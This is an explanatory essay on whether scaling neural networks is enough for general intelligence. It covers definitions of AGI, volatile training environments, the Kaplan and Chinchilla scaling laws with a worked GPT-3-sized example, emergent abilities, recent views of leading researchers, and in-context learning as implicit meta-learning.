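# Scaling, world models and changing environments as routes to general intelligence

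## The question and the terms it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for a machine that can deal with as wide a range of problems as a person can. Researchers disagree about how to build one. Some think enlarging neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots, is enough. Others think a system also needs parts designed to model the world and to learn, and must train in environments whose rules change.

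Some of the field's best-known figures disagree on this question. Before leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025, Yann LeCun said that scaling up language models would not by itself lead to human-level AI. His startup, AMI Labs, has since raised over a billion dollars to build an alternative. The online magazine Transformer reports this in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), but also sees little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

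### Networks, training and agents

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units and the connections between them. Its parameters are numbers, mostly the strengths of those connections, and "model size" is the number of parameters. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. The architecture is the system's fixed plan, which specifies its parts, how they connect and what each one is trained to do. Networks with the same architecture can differ a hundredfold in size.

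Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce an error score called the training loss. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), puts the loss at 8 bits per character for pure guessing, around 5 for a model that has learned only the frequencies of letters and spaces, and about 0.7 for people. The loss is an average over the training distribution, the source of the examples, so a glaring but rare fault barely changes it. Gwern estimates that a model that picks "he" or "she" at random scores less than 0.02 bits per character worse than one that always gets the pronoun right.

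A language model starts from existing text, whereas a reinforcement learning agent produces its own data by acting in an environment, which can be anything that returns observations and rewards, such as a game or a computer. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action, and training shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward. An episode is one run from start to reset. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this setup with a coin game. Each round, the player guesses how many of two coins will land heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which wins half the time. If each coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, the best policy is to guess two, which wins 64 per cent of rounds, and a player who keeps count of the results will learn this.

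That running count is a very small world model, which is a part or internal state of a system that predicts how the world will change, usually given an action. The policy "always guess one" has no world model.

### Three readings of "scaling alone"

Taken literally, "scaling alone" means adding parameters while keeping the data, training time and architecture the same. Few advocates of scaling hold this view, which is easy to criticize. In Gwern's statement of the scaling hypothesis, simple networks learn from "diverse experiences" at enormous scale, so varied data is part of the claim.

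Most advocates of scaling mean that parameters, data and compute (the amount of calculation used in training) should grow together. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has held a version of this view since 2017 and restated it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He lists seven things that matter: compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two matters of numerical stability. He thinks clever new methods matter very little. But breadth of data and choice of objective are not measures of size. Amodei gives the example of GPT-1, which trained on a narrow collection of stories and generalised poorly to other text. Generalisation came with GPT-2, which trained on a broad range of web text. GPT-2 was also more than ten times larger, so the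 comparison cannot separate the effect of broader data from the effect of size.

On a still wider reading, scaling covers any method that keeps improving as compute grows. This reading comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Chess programs beat the world champion in 1997 through massive search, after most researchers had spent years trying to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods, above all search and learning, and leave out their own ideas about space or objects. He nonetheless objects to language models. Patel, paraphrasing that objection, suggests that a system with the core of human learning would not need a specially built environment to learn Excel.

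On Sutton's reading, a world model that learns from video and plans by searching over possible actions is a scaling method, and only hand-coded knowledge is clearly excluded. This removes much of the supposed opposition between scaling and architecture. Gwern describes a similar middle position, the "weak" scaling hypothesis, and attributes it to DeepMind as of 2020. Under this hypothesis, researchers still have to invent the modules of a mind one by one, but each module will scale once found. The "strong" version needs only one scalable architecture, made ever larger. So showing that extra parameters alone bring little does not refute Amodei. Similarly, if a larger model also had better data and new training tasks, its success is weak evidence for the benefit of size.

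### Architecture and changing environments are separate demands

The opposing side makes two demands, often together, though a system can meet either without the other. The first is for an explicit architecture, with a designed part for predicting the world and perhaps others for memory or planning. The second is for environmental volatility, meaning that the rules of the training environment change while the agent acts in it.

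LeCun's programme is mostly about architecture. In the lecture slides *World Models*, LeCun (2026) proposes a modular system that predicts the outcomes of possible actions and searches for a sequence that achieves its goal. He advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning except to make repairs when a plan does not produce the predicted outcome. The article in Transformer gives reinforcement learning a larger place than the slides do, counting it as one of the two bets in LeCun's vision. V-JEPA 2, a video model that LeCun showcases, learned from a million hours of recorded video, which does not require an environment whose rules change.

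In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) think that transformers, the architecture of current language models, already learn well enough that data, rather than architecture, is now the bottleneck. In their view, a system needs a continual supply of new tasks at the edge of its ability. They expect training data to remain a fundamental limit even if someone supplied the missing pieces of architecture, including hierarchical planning in a world model.

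Reinforcement learning does not always involve a volatile environment either. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level under rules that never changed. To show whether size, architecture or training distribution matters, an experiment has to vary one of them and hold the other two fixed.

### Rival definitions of general intelligence

Researchers also disagree about what would count as success. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, sorts definitions of AGI by the range of tasks they cover and by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only to learn them. The choice between doing and learning biases the answer before any evidence is considered.

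Definitions based on breadth count the tasks a system can perform. OpenAI's charter, for example, refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such definitions favour scaling, because it does not matter how a system acquired a skill, and every job that developers add to the training data counts as progress. Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody can assess whether a system meets such a definition, because the list of tasks to check keeps growing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, argues that performance definitions can be so loose that existing systems trivially meet them.

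Legg and Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum runs over all computable environments in which the total reward can't exceed 1. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. Deep Blue, the 1997 chess machine, scores very low because it fails at almost everything except chess. An agent doesn't know in advance which environment it faces, so being able to learn raises its score. The measure places no limits on the agent's internal design and doesn't penalize earlier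 training, so a scaled-up network and a designed architecture are scored on equal terms. The drawback is that the score can only be approximated, not computed.

The weights also depend on the reference computer that runs the programs. Switching to another changes K by at most a constant number of bits, but because K is in the exponent, that constant can change a weight by a large factor. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) takes any computable policy and constructs an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, then gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. If the reference computer gives that environment enough weight, following the policy becomes the best strategy. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest score under the original weights, can then score close to the minimum, while any computable policy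 can score close to the maximum.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks depart from what it has met before. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't account for built-in knowledge or experience. Chollet argues that it should, because developers can use either one to produce skill at a known task. A lookup table that matches each situation to the nearest stored one could master any video game, given enough stored examples, and be useless at anything else. OpenAI Five, a program for the game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players below champion level had found strategies that beat it reliably.

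This definition disfavors scaling because it counts extra data against a system. The size of the disadvantage depends on what is included in the count. Amodei conceded to Patel that language models need trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and people do not, but he placed that training somewhere between human learning and human evolution, which also shaped the brain over a long time. This comparison defends scaling less well than it might, because Chollet would also count inherited knowledge against a system if it went beyond what people are born with. The tests that go with Chollet's definition are the ARC-AGI series, whose third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns, however, that such a series may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

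LeCun defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish new tasks "with no prior training or with minimal training". This definition favours world models, because a system that can predict the results of its actions can plan for a task it has never practised. LeCun's examples are a ten-year-old who clears the dinner table without lessons and a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours. But the ten-year-old has handled plates for years, and LeCun calculates that a four-year-old has already taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, slightly more than the text used to train a large language model. "Minimal training" must then mean minimal training on the task itself, after a great deal of training on other things. By that standard, a language model that learns a task from a few examples could also count as intelligent.

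All four definitions assume a distribution of tasks. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, any two algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so an algorithm that does better on some problems must do worse on others. The disagreement over whether people are generally intelligent is largely about which problems to include. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people are specialists. Their example is chess, where it is not hard to write a program that plays far better than Magnus Carlsen, the best human player. Hassabis and Elon Musk reply that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that, with real limits on all three, a brain can learn to solve only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. That seems right, but it matters little to someone who cares only about the problems people actually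 have.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, the probability of each, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. A claim of AGI that omits any of these has no meaning. Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small shift in the task distribution can make a system no longer qualify as AGI. If "small" means that little probability moves between tasks, an average score between 0 and 1 can change by no more than the amount moved, so only the pass-or-fail label is fragile. But the average itself can collapse if "small" means that each task changes only slightly. Jiang and colleagues avoid an absolute label by comparing models on a given set of tasks. They call one model more general than another if it meets a passing standard on more of the tasks and does at least as well on every task the other passes.

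### Changing rules, changing data and noise

The phrase "changing environments" is as loosely defined as "scaling alone". Suppose an agent trains by playing cards at a club, where each game is one episode consisting of many hands.

| | What happens at the card table | What can stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Task diversity | Before each game the dealer secretly decides whether high or low cards win. The rule holds until the game ends. | The rule within a game, and the odds of each rule |
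| Volatility | The dealer may switch between high and low in the middle of a game, without saying so. | The odds of a switch |
| Drift | Over several months the club gives up these games for others with trump suits. | The rules within any one game |
| Noise | The shuffle deals a good player a bad hand. | All the rules |

The differences matter because each condition requires something different from the player. Under task diversity, the player can use the first few hands to find the rule and then rely on it. Under volatility, it must keep checking whether the rule still holds. A policy that handles both may still go out of date under drift, when people no longer play the games it trained on.

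Researchers have formal counterparts for the first two. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review, distinguishes hidden-parameter problems, in which the agent faces one fixed but unknown task that may be drawn afresh for each episode, from hidden-mode problems, in which the task itself changes over time regardless of what the agent does. Everyday usage is less consistent. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a thesis, applies the word "non-stationary" both to tasks that differ between episodes and to rules that shift within one. Jiang and colleagues call a simulator "static" even if every episode looks different, so long as the set of possible variations stays the same throughout training. The same card club could therefore be non-stationary in the thesis and static in their paper. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, proposes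 describing each case by what changes, when it changes and what evidence of the change the agent gets. These distinctions matter because an agent that copes with an announced change of scoring may still be unable to detect a hidden change of rules.

Noise is the easiest of these to confuse with volatility, since both produce surprises. A player who keeps losing with high cards may be unlucky, or the dealer may have switched the rules. How far a learner moves its estimate after a surprise is called the learning rate, and it should be higher when there is more volatility and lower when there is more noise. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, argue that a learner therefore has to estimate both at once. *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance*, a drug study of human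 learning, describes how to tell them apart. Volatility makes successive outcomes more alike, while noise makes them less alike, so the card player's losses would be more persistent after a rule change than during a run of bad luck.

People seem to use this clue without being aware of it. In *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning*, adding noise to a volatile task made participants learn more slowly, but adding it to a stable task did not change their learning rate. Their answers afterwards about how volatile and how noisy each block had been did not reflect the actual differences between blocks.

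## What adding parameters does, and where it stops

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size or the amount of data or compute used to train it. To find one, researchers train many models of different sizes, record the final loss of each and fit a curve to the results. They can then extend the curve to models that nobody has built yet. This forecast is useful because a developer can usually afford to train a very large model only once.

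### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When data and training time were plentiful, the loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L is the loss on text held back from training, and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode vocabulary and position. With an exponent of 0.076, each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, cutting it by about 5 per cent. At that rate, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. A similar law for the amount of data has an exponent of 0.095, so doubling the data cuts the loss by about 6 per cent.

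The scaling law for parameters holds only while data is plentiful, and vice versa. Kaplan and colleagues found diminishing returns when either parameters or data stayed fixed while the other grew. They estimated that a model with eight times the parameters needs about five times the data to avoid a performance penalty.

They also found that a transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters, so the network's proportions hardly mattered. But the type of network did matter. The LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, matched the transformer on tokens early in a passage but fell behind on later ones, and adding parameters did not close that gap.

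### Chinchilla and the balance between size and data

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a model should have 5.5 times the parameters and train on only 1.8 times the data. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this split favors parameters, even though data has the larger exponent, because a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Developers followed the advice and trained most large models of the next two years on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

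In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and found instead that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. They attribute the disagreement partly to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to a model's parameters, which developers lower gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models. A model halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than it would if the schedule matched the length of its run, so short runs looked worse than they were. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller, and the trend bends slightly as models grow.

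To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks. Chinchilla also used a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, which may explain part of its advantage. But in a smaller test with matching settings, a model of the size Hoffmann's method recommended also beat a larger one of the size Kaplan's recommended.

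Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is again the number of parameters, this time including those for vocabulary, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect model. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text. A and B set the starting size of these two terms, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

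Some of these values are wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in one of Hoffmann's charts and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added a further error of about 13 per cent to the data term at typical dataset sizes.

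The correction strengthens the main finding. At Chinchilla's scale, the original constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues used. The new constants imply about 20. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data from the chart again and found that parameters and data should grow at equal rates, though with much more uncertainty than Hoffmann and colleagues reported.

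### A worked example at the size of GPT-3

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two tokens per parameter. With the published constants, the parameter term is 406.4 / (1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.34, or about 0.06, and the data term is 410.7 / (3 × 10¹¹)^0.28, or about 0.25. Adding E to these two terms gives a predicted loss of about 2.00.

The table shows the same calculation for Gopher, Chinchilla and a hypothetical model with unlimited parameters and GPT-3's amount of data. All the figures assume Hoffmann's training text, so they are not the losses that OpenAI measured for GPT-3.

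| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss | Predicted loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.002 | 2.009 |
| Size of Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 | 2.000 |
| Unlimited parameters | ∞ | 300 billion | 0 | 0.251 | 1.941 | 1.949 |
| Size of Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 | 1.974 |

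Unlimited parameters would lower the loss of the GPT-3-sized model by only 0.06. Unlimited data with the same number of parameters would lower it by 0.25 using the published constants, or by 0.13 using the 2024 constants. Under the published constants, Chinchilla has a slightly lower loss than a model with unlimited parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Under the 2024 constants it doesn't, but a model trained on that many tokens would still need about 2.2 trillion parameters to match Chinchilla, more than thirty times as many as Chinchilla has.

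The gains from adding parameters without more data run out, which counts against "scaling alone" in its literal sense. At GPT-3's size, most of those gains were already gone. Kaplan's law for parameters and data together puts a similar limit on them, although Kaplan et al. recommended larger models. If parameters and data grow together, the parameter and data terms in the Chinchilla formula both keep shrinking.

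### What a lower loss leaves open

Even a gain of 0.06 may matter. These losses are in nats per token, so a drop of 0.06 means that the model gives the correct next token about 6 per cent more probability on average. Assuming about four characters per token, that is roughly 0.02 bits per character, about the same as Gwern's estimate of the benefit of always choosing the right pronoun. So the formula can show that adding parameters would remove little more loss, but not how much ability the model would gain as a result.

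Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law predicts the loss on one training distribution, web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They also tested their models, trained only on those pages, on books, Wikipedia and other web pages. The loss on these texts was somewhat higher but fell in parallel as the models grew. This is evidence that improvement carries over to another distribution, though all of these were collections of ordinary written text. It doesn't show whether a model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, or notice when they change.

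The best balance between model size and data also depends somewhat on the text. Hoffmann and colleagues got nearly the same balance on a second web collection and on computer code, but Besiroglu and colleagues cite later work in which the best balance had fewer tokens per parameter when the text was better. A scaling law therefore describes the effect of size for a given architecture and kind of data, and a developer who changes either has to fit it again.

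### The scaling hypothesis at its strongest

The scaling hypothesis goes further than any scaling law because it makes a claim about general intelligence, not just loss. Gwern argues for it in *The Scaling Hypothesis* by considering what a model must learn to keep getting better at predicting text. Most of the early improvement comes from spelling and grammar. After that, the model can improve only by getting rarer and harder things right, such as whether ice cream in a freezer will melt, or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak. A model that predicted text as well as people do would have to get nearly all of this right, and Gwern asks on what grounds anyone could then deny that it understands.

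Such a model might instead reach a low loss by memorising, but Gwern argues that this works only while there is little to memorise. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, but it can't store every sum on the internet. With enough examples, the simplest way to predict the answers accurately is to do the arithmetic. The same reasoning applies to learning new tasks. If a model meets thousands of slightly different tasks, a general method for picking them up takes up less space than a separate solution for each. Gwern thinks this is why GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its input, although nobody had designed it to.

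This argument depends on varied data as much as on size. A large network has room for the general solution, but narrow solutions fail only when it is trained on a wide range of problems. So someone who calls for more varied training environments disagrees with Gwern only if they think the existing stock of text is not varied enough.

Gwern also lists reasons for doubt. There might not be enough of the necessary text. Models might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason, or abstraction might require a different architecture. Before GPT-3, Gwern found the argument logically sound but unconvincing, like a magic trick. Evidence that the curves kept going changed Gwern's mind, but it doesn't show how far they will go.

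In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton reaches a similar conclusion from the history of AI, which he explains mainly by the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if their computers will stay the same, and if they did, building in human knowledge would improve results. Over a somewhat longer period, though, computers become far more powerful, and methods that can use the extra power overtake the rest. Besides chess and Go, Sutton cites speech recognition, where statistical methods displaced hand-built models of words and the vocal tract, and computer vision, where learned features displaced hand-designed edge detectors.

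Sutton's vision example is less one-sided than he makes it. He notes that modern networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Convolution builds in an assumption about space, and it scaled very well. The history supports general methods over detailed knowledge, but it doesn't show that having no built-in structure is best. The essay never mentions the number of parameters.

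### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reported that many abilities do not improve smoothly with scale, even if loss falls smoothly. The paper defines an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some tasks, models performed no better than chance up to a certain scale and then improved sharply. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, puts the 2022 paper's list at 137 abilities. This was encouraging for the scaling hypothesis, since any ability that models still lacked might appear at the next size up.

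Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time scores about 0.1 per cent. At 80 per cent per token it scores 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent it scores 60 per cent. The score jumps even though accuracy per token improves steadily. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues found mostly smooth curves when they plotted results with continuous measures, although they accepted that some jumps could be genuine.

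Later work suggests that some improvements are sudden. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their loss instead of their size. On certain tasks, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* found that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time in small models, so sudden change doesn't require a large model.

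Du and colleagues also found that models with the same loss performed equally well on a variety of tasks, whatever their size, provided they had the same architecture, training text and method of splitting text into tokens. Under those conditions, size matters only because it lowers the loss. Together with the Chinchilla formula, this limits what adding parameters alone can achieve. With 300 billion training tokens, the formula's published constants don't allow a loss below 1.94, so an ability that requires a loss of 1.9 would never appear, however many parameters a developer added. Training on more data could still lower the loss enough for it to appear.

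### What has driven progress in 2025 and 2026

Developers now follow pretraining on text with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Transformer credits this second stage with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but notes that most of what models know still comes from pretraining.

Estimates of how much each ingredient contributes are rough. Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* is an interview from late 2025 with a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the startup Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever thought companies were by then using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, but he was going by what people wrote on Twitter. Spending also doesn't measure progress. Sutskever pointed out that each attempt at a long task uses a lot of compute and teaches the model relatively little.

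A more recent estimate gives most of the credit to data. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026) that people had greatly underestimated mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model trains on large amounts of synthetic reasoning. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese report on the conversation, says he thought this stage takes a model 80 per cent of the way to its final form. If so, much of what looks like the effect of reinforcement learning comes from a different training distribution. But this is one researcher's spoken estimate, and there is no agreed way to measure how far a model has progressed towards its final form.

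The effect of reinforcement learning is hard to separate from the effect of the compute a model uses to answer questions. Sutskever describes models that take thousands of steps of thought or action before they produce a solution for grading. A model trained this way also uses more compute whenever it answers a question, so part of the gain comes from longer reasoning, which adds no parameters.

Better algorithms are just as hard to isolate, because they often act like extra compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher on the same compute budget, mainly by dividing it differently between model size and training data. Sutskever expects a similar saving from value functions, which estimate how well a task is going partway through, so the model doesn't have to wait for the final result. He thinks anything a value function makes possible is also possible without one, only more slowly. He acknowledges that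 it is unclear whether such improvements count as scaling.

Reinforcement learning, the newer kind of training, has no equivalent of the Chinchilla formula. Patel told Dario Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that it has no publicly known scaling law. Amodei answered that it follows the same pattern as pretraining, with performance rising by a similar amount each time training grows by the same factor, across a wide range of tasks. Outsiders can't yet check this the way Besiroglu and colleagues checked Chinchilla.

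### Where the leading figures stand now

Sutskever calls the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks a new age of research has begun, "just with big computers". He says pretraining will run out of data, and he doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. Companies liked scaling, he says, because it was a low-risk way to invest, whereas research might produce nothing. More fundamentally, he says models generalise far worse than people. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a less successful career than a classmate who practised for 100.

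Sutskever still sees a use for scale. In July 2026 his company made a deal with the chipmaker Nvidia that increases the company's compute about tenfold. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," he said, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). His position is now close to the weak scaling hypothesis, which holds that researchers must first find the right method and can then scale it up.

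Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years. Earlier in 2026 he had said three to five, and in April he named compute as the biggest bottleneck, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026). He sees hard problems ahead but no insurmountable ones. He also gave even odds that one or two big ideas are missing, so his forecast does not imply that existing methods will be enough. He may expect someone to find the missing ideas soon.

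Amodei comes closest to saying they will be enough, and he regards reinforcement learning as one more objective that can scale. John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI and one of the three researchers in Patel's September conversation, has a similar timetable. He expects that in perhaps three to four years AI will surpass the best human experts at all intellectual work done on a computer.

Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten and took part in the same conversation, is less sure that the curve will continue by itself. He compares AI to Moore's law, the long improvement in computer chips that looked smooth but depended on a series of separate inventions. AI may need a new invention of that kind to keep improving, and he worries that today's models won't be able to produce it.

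## How a plain sequence model learns to adapt within its context

In-context learning is a model's ability to adapt to what it has just read while its parameters stay fixed, as GPT-3 did when it picked up tasks from examples in its input. It matters to the dispute because a plain network that learns this way already does part of the job that critics of scaling want a designed component to do.

### Two coins

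Suppose a network trains on sequences of coin tosses. Before each sequence, the experimenter picks one of two coins at random and uses it for the whole sequence. One coin lands heads 20 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. The network has to predict each toss from the earlier ones, without being told which coin is in use.

*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) gives the best possible prediction for any collection of sources:

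P(next | context) = Σ P(source | context) × P(next | context, source)

The sum is over all sources. The first factor is the probability of a source given the sequence so far, and the second is the probability that that source would produce the next item.

Suppose the first three tosses are heads, heads, tails. The 80 per cent coin produces that sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and the 20 per cent coin with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. Both coins were equally likely at the start, so the probability that the coin is the 80 per cent one is now 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8. The right prediction for heads on the next toss is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, up from 0.5 before the first toss.

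To predict well, the network has to infer which coin it faces, even though it is trained only to predict the next toss. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed that training a network with memory on many such sources leads it towards the Bayesian prediction. This is meta-learning, or learning to learn. A slow outer loop adjusts the parameters over thousands of sequences, while a fast inner loop changes only the network's memory of earlier tosses within each sequence.

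If every training sequence used the 80 per cent coin, the best prediction would always be 0.8, and the network would learn to give it even after a long run of tails. If the experimenter chose the coin again before every toss, the network would also learn a constant, 0.5. Adapting within a sequence improves predictions only when something differs between sequences but stays the same within each one.

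Text is like this. A reader doesn't know a document's language, subject, author or format at the first word, but these mostly stay the same throughout. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe today's leading models as "implicitly" meta-trained for this reason. They add that a real network may fall short of the Bayesian ideal if it has too little capacity or data, if training goes badly, or if the input is unlike anything in training.

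### Which data and which architecture

The formula doesn't guarantee that a network will find this solution. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested when it does. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence showed eight characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character whose label the network had to supply. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either store the labels in its parameters or find a matching character among the eight and copy its label.

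Two tests distinguished these strategies. In the test for in-context learning, the network saw four drawings of each of two characters that were absent from training. The characters were randomly labelled 0 and 1, so guessing would score 50 per cent. In the test for stored knowledge, the network had to label a character from training that didn't appear among the eight examples.

Burstiness, the tendency of an item to turn up in clusters, as a surname does in a news story, had a strong effect. In the bursty sequences, the character to be labelled appeared three times among the eight examples, and so did a second character, so that copying the most common label would not work. The more of these sequences the training data contained, the better the network learned from context and the less it stored. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping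 the images, made each one rarer and strengthened in-context learning further. It also helped to give each character several possible labels, one of which held for the length of a sequence. More varied drawings of each character helped too, although they made the problem harder.

Language has all these features. Words come in clusters, most are rare, and many change meaning with context. A word's frequency is also roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the first. When Chan and colleagues gave their characters this distribution, the network stored the labels of the most common characters and could still learn new ones from context. It learned only from context when all characters were equally frequent, and could no longer learn from context when the frequencies were much more skewed.

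They then replaced the transformer with recurrent networks, including an LSTM, with the same number of layers, layer size and number of parameters. None of the recurrent networks beat chance at in-context learning, even after a search over training settings. Transformers also failed when the data lacked burstiness or had too few characters, so in-context learning in this experiment depended on both the architecture and the data.

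### How many tasks it takes

A predictor built for only two coins does badly with a third. Suppose a new coin gives 60 heads in 100 tosses. The formula, which allows for only the two training coins, puts the chance of heads at almost exactly 0.8. A simpler rule adds one each to the counts of heads and tails, then takes the proportion of heads, which gives 61/102, or about 0.6. That rule is slightly worse on the two training coins but works for any coin.

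Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, looked for the point at which a transformer moves from the first kind of predictor to the second. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The model saw up to 16 examples, each with eight numbers and their weighted sum plus noise, and had to predict the sums. The researchers varied how many lists of weights appeared in training and compared the model with two exact methods. One averages the training lists, giving more influence to those that fit the examples better. The other, ridge regression, can estimate any list of weights.

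With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the method restricted to those tasks and failed on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression. The turning point lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training data on the same tasks made the model worse at new ones below that point and better above it.

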